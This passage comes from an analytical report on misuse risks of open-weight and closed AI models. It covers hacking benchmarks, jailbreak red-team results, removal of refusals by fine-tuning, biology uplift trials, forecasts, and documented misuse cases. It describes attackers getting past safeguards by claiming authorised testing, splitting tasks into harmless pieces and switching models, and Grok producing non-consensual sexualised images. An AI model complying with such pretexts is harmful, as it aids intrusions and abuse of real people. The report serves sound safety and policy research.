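The cost differences are similar for short tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Le Fil IA (2026), an AI-written French news site, reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on Chrome for only $20.40 in Anthropic's tests. That figure may leave out the cost of failed attempts.

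Low prices partly make up for lower reliability, because an attacker can afford to try again. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did on the simulated network, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Retrying would work less well against a real company, because each failure might alert somebody.

Hardware costs therefore deter hobbyists more than organised criminals or states. They still preserve some central control, because people who cannot buy the chips must use a hosting or cloud company.

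### How long defenders have

Defenders can use the lag to adapt if they get the closed model early and its safeguards keep attackers from using it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. The defenders had less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights were public. A company that installs security updates within days can fix many vulnerabilities in that time, but a hospital that has to replace old equipment may not have finished ordering the replacements.

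In the worked example with invented numbers, a ten-month delay would prevent 51% of successful attacks if defence is slow, while a four-month delay would prevent 26%. If defence is fast, the figures are 87% and 66%. Faster defence can therefore compensate for a shorter delay.

A commentary in Lawfare concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". Today's hardware requirements make the desktop prediction premature. The advice to concentrate on defence is sound, but delaying criminals' access by even a few months is worthwhile if defenders use the time.

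### Why the hacking lag says little about biology

AISI warns that its results cannot be applied to other capabilities, and biology is probably quite different. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a developer can train a model on huge numbers of practice attempts. Checking whether a biological procedure works takes a laboratory and often weeks. An open-weight developer might therefore catch up more slowly in practical biology than in hacking, but faster in ordinary biological knowledge, since textbooks and papers are available to everyone.

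The published tests do not settle how far open-weight models trail closed ones at helping a beginner in a laboratory. GLM-5.2 scored about as well as the best closed models on multiple-choice science questions, but answering these is very different from giving that help. GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

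Even an identical lag would give defenders less protection in biology, because a vaccine takes so much longer than a software patch.

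## Experiments: whether safeguards hold and whether access helps attackers

CAISI tested closed models without their filters, so its scores do not measure how well the safeguards work. Other researchers have tested the safeguards by attacking them, and have also run trials in which people attempt biology tasks with and without AI. The risk depends on both how much a model could help attackers and whether they can get that help despite the safeguards.

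### How a closed provider layers its safeguards

A provider that takes misuse seriously usually relies on four safeguards:

1. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests.
2. Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise dangerous material, read the user's request and the model's answer and can block either.
3. Staff and software search the logs for patterns that no single message reveals, such as a long series of innocent-looking questions about parts of one dangerous project.
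4. The provider bans users who keep trying.

Attackers look for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on nearly any harmful question. Many companies strengthened their defences in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, several added safeguards to new models because, after their own tests, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

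Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of classifiers. In the first, reported in February 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the system also refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more practical version and ran an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, of which 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and needed 23.7% more computing.

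Anthropic then invited the public to try to get this version to answer eight questions it was meant to refuse. In a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak.

A cheaper system followed in January 2026. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests, and testers found one serious weakness in 1,700 hours. On a service with 100 million harmless requests a day, reducing the rate from 0.38% to 0.05% would prevent 330,000 wrongful refusals a day. These rates are averages, and a biologist who works on viruses will have harmless requests refused much more often than somebody who wants a recipe.

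Monitoring and bans matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 20%. The attacker can open another account, which is one reason providers verify their customers' identities.

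Anthropic designed these tests and chose what to publish, so outside results are valuable. In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But the time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

Seven hours is not much for a determined group with the right skills, but it is probably enough to stop many people who have a violent idea and no experience of attacking AI models. A provider can also fix a jailbreak once it learns of it.

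Most users never encounter defences this strong. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, that developers are distributing models with advanced biological and chemical abilities behind safeguards that people can consistently get around. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several closed models from 2025 and a set of difficult biology questions. They found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could also be used for harm. The novices were answering test questions, many of which a student could reasonably ask, so this is less alarming than it sounds. It does suggest that safeguards aimed at weapons let through a lot of useful biology, as they must if biologists are to keep using the models.

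### Why the safeguards come off a downloaded model

Three of the four safeguards depend on a provider, so somebody who downloads a model has only its trained refusal to overcome.

Refusal is easy to undo because developers usually add it late. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on trillions of tokens of text. Later training teaches it to refuse some requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights. A fairly small amount of further training can remove the refusals without teaching the model any biology. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so most attackers don't need to do this themselves.

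*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. A company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions may therefore make it less safe without noticing.

Z.ai helped write this framework, which came out in November 2026. About ten weeks earlier, the company had released the weights of GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Anthropic had found easy to get past. The framework concludes that developers of open-weight models should act on signs of dangerous ability earlier than they would with a closed model. It adds that the largest models are expensive to fine-tune and run, so for now the risk comes mainly from attackers with money. The expense does limit who can fine-tune these models, but one person can do it and give the result to everyone else.

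### Keeping the knowledge out

If an attacker can always remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance*, a study from August 2025, tested this by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. The researchers trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. A strict filter dropped every document containing terms on a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. In a gentler version, a classifier checked the documents caught by the list, and those classified as harmless were put back.

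The filtered models had much less knowledge of dangerous biology than the unfiltered one and were about as good at other things. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on the study, estimated that filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

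The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information it never learned if somebody gives it the relevant documents. The researchers combined filtering with training that disrupts the model's internal processing when a conversation turns to dangerous biology, and this combination resisted tampering best. An attacker who already has the right papers is still better off than one who doesn't, but also needed less help to begin with.

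It is unclear whether filtering works as well on a large model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has more than 200 times as many weights as the models in this study, and a larger model may learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss, its open-weight model of 2025. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers publish too little about their filters to allow comparison. Filtering has not always lasted in specialised models either. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* discusses a biological design model whose developers left out risky data, but other people undid the exclusion after release.

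To decide whether gpt-oss was safe to release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it, as an attacker might, to be as good as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it did slightly better than existing open-weight models. OpenAI released the weights in August 2025, partly because of these results.

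This is a much better test than asking the unaltered model harmful questions and counting the refusals. But it shows only what OpenAI could achieve with the methods of mid-2025, and anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can try better methods later. Comparing the model with other open-weight ones can also miss risk that builds up in small increments, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

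A third idea is modular training, which Anthropic and the AI research company AE Studio worked on in 2026. The developer trains the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part, which can then be deleted. In December 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried such a method on a small model trained on Wikipedia, to remove its knowledge of biology. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a common method of removing knowledge from a finished model. If this works for large models, a developer could train one model, serve all of it to approved biologists and let everyone download a version without the dangerous part.

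Casper and colleagues list sixteen unsolved technical problems with open-weight safety. One is that some dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. A developer can leave most of virology out of a model that writes business emails, but people who repair software flaws need a model that can find them. Another is that a model may infer dangerous facts from harmless data. Casper and colleagues do not expect a permanent solution, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Researchers can hope to make removing the safeguards so laborious that few attackers bother.

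Keeping a model's weights private offers less protection if others can rebuild the model. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) introduced a test of whether AI agents can recreate biological AI tools from the little that their developers have published. AISI expects the agents to get better at this.

### Early trials of uplift

Whether this matters for biology depends on how much AI helps attackers. In 2023, three groups of three or four students without scientific training used language models to plan a biological attack as an exercise. They collected much relevant information, but no students attempted the same task without AI, so the exercise could not show whether AI gave them an advantage.

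Two better studies appeared in early 2024. RAND, an American research organisation, assigned 45 people with varying expertise to teams that had either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts then scored the teams' attack plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reports that the teams with AI did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the benefit from GPT-4 as mild at most and not statistically significant.

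Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, disagreed with the many people who found these results reassuring. They thought researchers had exaggerated how much attackers depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and struggle to write down. In their view, the models of the time could already guide somebody from synthetic DNA to a live virus.

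The studies could not settle this argument because the participants only wrote plans and answers. A plan that looks good to an expert can fail in the laboratory, and a person with a mediocre plan may succeed by trial and error. Settling the argument required an experiment in which novices did the laboratory work themselves.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, an American non-profit organisation, ran a trial to measure how AI models affect novices' performance in biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in how to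 use AI before learning which group they were in.

The participants then had 39 sessions of four hours each in a well-equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to find the right materials in an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

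The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same, among those who attended nearly all sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

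The AI group did no better on the main measure, but it did somewhat better at growing cells and finished that task about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

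The main result is imprecise because so few participants succeeded. The data are compatible with a success rate with AI anywhere between a quarter and 2.6 times the rate without it. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would succeed. At the lower rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for these models and these people, but it does not show that AI made no difference.

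Participants' views are consistent with a modest effect. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model, and it is easier to learn how to handle cells by watching somebody do it.

The trial used closed models, but their developers had switched off the safety classifiers for it, which made it more like using an open-weight model. By early 2026, open-weight models had roughly caught up with mid-2025 closed models in general ability. If they had also caught up in biology, the trial gives a rough idea of how much a novice could get from a downloaded model at that time. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and avoid attention, which the trial left out. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might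 be more motivated than a paid volunteer.

Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, some of whom spent up to 13 hours on a problem. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting as much from them as they could. Ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice problems, which makes the exact figure rather uncertain, but an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

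| Trial | Models from | Participants | Task | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2023 | 45, mixed expertise | Plan an attack | Not significant |
| OpenAI | 2023 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Answer questions on making a threat | Slight, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | 57 novices | Solve biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Not significant on the main measure |

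### Why a null result goes out of date

Results from AI trials go out of date faster than those from drug trials, which remain informative for decades because the drug stays the same. AI companies released four new leading models during the Active Site trial, according to a co-author of the trial writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Hong and colleagues published the trial's results in February 2026, six months after the last session.

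A later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), examined whether newer models would have made a difference. It reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the task of assembling DNA. Participants first had to choose the right pieces and method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then do the work by hand. The original analysis suggested that 56 people had chosen correctly and only 12 had then succeeded, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

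The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did. The AI models had often given bad advice about which materials to use, and the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested no longer made several of these mistakes. The newer models also handled the badly worded questions that novices tend to ask better than the older ones did.

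If all 60 people who began the task had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed it instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may have been more careful in general. It also covers only one of the three central tasks, and most of these people might still have failed to produce the virus. But it shows how a better model could change the result without teaching anybody manual skills.

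*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, evading DNA screening and automating laboratory work. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a biological disaster. They scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it, although none of the plans was fully workable. These results come from written plans and computer tasks, so a new laboratory trial could again find less uplift than they suggest.

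The METR article suggests running such trials about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. Deciding what to do between trials is harder. If a closed model turns out to help attackers more than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards, so a somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a few months. The article points out that this reasoning fails for irreversible releases. A developer of open-weight models has to judge the risk before release and leave a margin for what later research might find.

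### What forecasters expect

No experiment can show how often people will actually cause epidemics, so researchers have asked for forecasts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, under various assumptions about AI. The median answers of the experts were as follows, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study:

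| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with mandatory DNA screening and closed, safeguarded models | 0.4% |

The two measures in the last row would remove about two-thirds of the risk, and nearly nine-tenths of the part that AI had added. But the forecast assumes that major economies require DNA companies to screen customers and orders, and that the most capable models stay closed and have safeguards against jailbreaks. At the end of 2026, the United States requires screening only for federally funded buyers, and anyone can download GLM-5.3. The 0.4% is for both measures together, so it does not show how much keeping models closed would achieve by itself. DNA screening would work against users of both open and closed models.

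The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus is surely more dangerous than doing well on a written test, yet the experts assigned the higher risk to the test result. Perhaps they assumed that a model with such a score would have other dangerous abilities. Either way, the difference between 1.25% and 1.5% should not be taken seriously.

Experts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Most did not expect it to match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Experts then expected the same generation of models to help more in the laboratory than it did. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including superforecasters (people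 with a record of accurate forecasts), to predict the Active Site results.

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their estimates were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though there were only 17 of them, so their larger error could be partly due to chance.

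Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Sixty-five people answered again after hearing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Respondents would put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, but they did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

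Forecasts of rare events are difficult to check. If the true risk of such an epidemic is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 97%, and if the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so a decade without an epidemic would hardly help to distinguish the two. Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to rare events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) nonetheless treats the results of an earlier tournament, with 170 superforecasters and experts, as probably the best available estimates of the risk of biological catastrophe. The two groups disagreed substantially.

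GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead builds an estimate from its parts. It divides an attack into stages with a six-parameter model and draws on past cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. This makes it easier to see which assumption most affects the result. Trials like Active Site's can improve some of the inputs, but others, such as how many people want to cause a pandemic, remain largely guesswork.

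The forecasts are most useful for comparing policies, because a forecaster who is too pessimistic about epidemics in general may still judge correctly that DNA screening would help. Even a small yearly risk can justify a fairly expensive precaution. Cutting the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would save at least 850 lives a year on average if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, and many more if some killed millions. But a ban on open-weight models on these grounds would rest on a number for which informed people's estimates vary 200-fold.

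## Observed misuse of closed and open AI models

The best-documented cases of AI misuse involve hacking, propaganda and sexual images. Most reports of closed-model misuse come from the companies that run the models, while investigators of open-weight misuse depend mainly on evidence that attackers leave behind.

### Hackers who used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company, and divided the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few decisions in each attack.

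Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned the accounts, and alerted victims and the authorities.

If people do only a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude invented some of its findings, such as passwords that did not work, and people had to check them. Anthropic also could not know how well the group would have done without Claude.

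Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were unusual, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like. The hackers included:

| Attackers | Targets | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably the group known as Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Email from at least eight organisations |
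| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Companies in software, aviation, energy and other industries | More than a terabyte of data from one company alone |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student records and access to a retailer's systems |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including European political parties and media | Internal access to at least 14 |

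Anthropic says it disrupted each operation and, where appropriate, shared what it had learned with the authorities and other companies. It does not explain how it first noticed these hackers, so outsiders cannot judge how many similar ones it would miss.

The attacks relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. AI mostly made the work faster and cheaper. For example, the Russian group's AI agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise its malware and, if so, rebuilt it. The group was trying to deny defenders the time they usually gain when they learn to detect a tool.

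Some of the attackers weren't Anthropic's customers. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the provider. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key gives the attacker free computing, and the activity is logged under the rightful owner's account. As with hacked cloud accounts, know-your-customer checks would not have helped.

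Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found none of this misuse on its Fable and Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may be part of the reason, but attackers also had little opportunity to use either model, because Mythos was available only to selected partners and Fable did not open to the public until June 2026. One Russian-speaking gang attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success.

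### Propaganda that few people read

Providers can also catch propaganda while its authors are still writing it. One of Anthropic's cases began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic had been using Claude to write pro-Russian stories for a local radio station. The user asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic removed the account, which it might not have found without the tip.

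Another customer, which Anthropic identified as a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anybody seems to have read them. Anthropic removed this account too. The number of articles is a poor measure of the harm, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot follow a campaign once the content leaves its service. It has to rely on social media companies, journalists and researchers to track it from there.

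In October 2026, OpenAI similarly banned accounts connected with a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Russians had used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranians had placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. Bans make such campaigns less convenient to run, but propagandists need only moderately good writing, which many open-weight models can produce.

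### Attacks that used open-weight models

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on Taiwan's government that AI agents had carried out with little supervision. The attackers used two free programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, which let a language model operate other software and pursue a goal for hours. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the agents launched 12 waves of attacks over about four days in early July. They mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employees' accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

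Dream learned this from a 160-megabyte archive of the attackers' files that it found online. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack and said it had detected it in July through its own monitoring. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the files suggested that the operator wrote Chinese, but Dream did not link the attack to a state or a known group.

CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes the models as open-source but does not name them. The attackers told the models that they were doing authorised security tests. They would not have needed to lie if they had first removed the models' refusals, so even people who could have fine-tuned the safeguards away seem to have found lying easier. Dream also stressed that building such a system takes careful human work, so a beginner could not simply download a model and repeat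 the attack.

Other attackers combined open-weight and closed models. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported on four groups active between May and August. They used mostly Claude and some DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article. One group broke into at least 15 health care organisations in Argentina, and another into government systems in Brazil and Colombia. All four got past the safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised testing, and they switched between models to exploit differences in what each refused.

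In almost all cases the groups used older models, and they exploited no new flaws. Two of them broke into numerous organisations with only simple software for directing their agents. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion that engineering is no longer the main barrier to running more of these attacks. Attackers are now limited by how many tokens they can pay for, which makes cheap open-weight models attractive even to those who have no trouble using Claude.

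Two suspected Chinese espionage campaigns also used more than one AI product. The security company Deepwatch describes attackers who used DeepSeek's V4-Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to carry out the commands, with targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports a campaign that used DeepSeek alongside another commercial model. If Anthropic bans such attackers, they lose only part of their system and can look for a replacement.

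These cases are weaker evidence about open distribution than they appear, because an attacker who used V4-Pro may have been a customer of DeepSeek or another host. That provider would have had logs and could have intervened. Bot Mutiny's account does not establish whether the four groups ran DeepSeek's models on their own machines.

### The missing GLM-5.3 disaster

GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, has been available to download since late August 2026. According to Blanco, within days developers published versions with the refusals removed. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but added that defenders could use it too.

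Nathan Lambert took a calmer view in his 6 October essay *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. More than a month after the release, he found little public evidence that much had changed, and nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. He thought that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden collapse. He also pointed out that most documented AI attacks involved closed models.

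Later that month, companies disclosed a burst of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October". A suspected Chinese-linked group used one of the flaws, PHP2Shell, in an attack that gave it full control of 25 servers and reached a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the attack as AI-assisted. The timing is only weak evidence that GLM-5.3 was involved, because many other models were available.

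On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier essay but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive repairs. He still thought finding a flaw was only one of several steps towards harm. The research organisation Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal with such a page would still have to get people to visit it.

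Lambert's original observation still seems to hold in early December, more than three months after the release. This counts against predictions that a freely available model of this kind would immediately cause a disaster. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime and espionage, which can go unnoticed for years, as the Juniper and Salt Typhoon intrusions did. Even when a victim discovers a break-in quickly, the traces on its network rarely show which model the attacker used.

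### Sexual images

The largest reported figures for misuse of both open and closed models involve sexual imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them removed, began reporting on AI-made images in 2023. It found that offenders mainly used Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. They could run it offline and make as many images as they liked without any company noticing.

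The best-known misuse of a hosted service involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women on X and asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly.

| Source and period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| IWF, one dark web forum, one month of 2023 | AI-made images | 20,254 |
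| IWF, 2024 | AI-made videos of child sexual abuse | 13 |
| IWF, 2025 | AI-made videos of child sexual abuse | 3,440 |
| The New York Times, nine days of Grok | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 11 days of Grok | Sexualised images of people | About 3 million |

The figures in this table count different things, so they do not show that the hosted model did a thousand times more harm. IWF analysts check each image or video against British law. Of the 20,254 forum images, they examined the 11,108 that looked most likely to be illegal and found that just under 3,000 were. The Grok estimates include many pictures that were degrading but legal.

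From a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 23,000 of Grok's 4.6 million images sexualised people who appeared to be children. The sample contained only about 100 such images, so chance alone could make the estimate wrong by about a fifth in either direction. The IWF's counts include only what its analysts find, and most privately made images never reach them. The rise from 13 videos to 3,440 is too large to be explained by better searching alone, but the IWF usually cannot tell which model made a particular video.

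xAI had every control that a central provider can have. It could have blocked requests to undress real people before it launched the feature, as its main competitors did. The failure was one of willingness, since the company had chosen to allow more sexual content than its rivals. On 9 January 2026 it limited image requests on X to paying users. On 14 January, under pressure from several governments, it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing.

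The fix was incomplete. Reuters journalists then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the subjects did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Rival chatbots refused the same kind of request.

Still, governments had somebody to pressure. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. Governments have no equivalent remedy for Stable Diffusion. Its developer filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0 in 2022, but people who wanted to make such images kept using the older version. Governments can prosecute people who make and share the images, and websites can remove specialised versions of the model, but neither measure removes the copies already on people's computers.

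Central provision also made the abuse easier. Running an image model at home takes some effort and a good graphics card, while anyone with an X account could ask Grok in a public reply. A provider that does not use its controls can therefore do more damage than a downloadable model, at least for a while, because millions of people already have access to its tool. People can also use the two kinds of tool together. In January the IWF found sexualised images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, and a forum user had then used a different AI tool to turn one of them into much more severe material.

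### Why closed models appear in more reports

Because nobody monitors downloaded models centrally, counts of reported cases exaggerate the share of misuse that involves closed ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with privately run open-weight models. Providers detect 40% of the attacks on their services, and outside investigators independently discover 5% of all attacks. The public will hear of 43 attacks with closed models and five with open-weight ones, a ratio of almost nine to one, although attackers used both equally. Lambert is right that most documented cases involve closed models, but the documented cases would look much the same if attackers used privately run open-weight models just as often.

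Evidence from outside investigators has its own bias, because they find careless attackers. All four groups in CrowdStrike's report had left their systems open on the internet, and Dream also worked from an exposed archive. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, recovered from attackers' computers. The logs came from applications such as Claude Code and Gemini, which mostly use models in the cloud, so they underrepresent private models too.

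The Talos logs are nevertheless useful because no provider selected them. Attackers in the logs usually got past refusals simply by claiming to have permission. One attacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. This is direct evidence that refusals can lead someone to switch to a model without safeguards, though a single case cannot show how often that happens.

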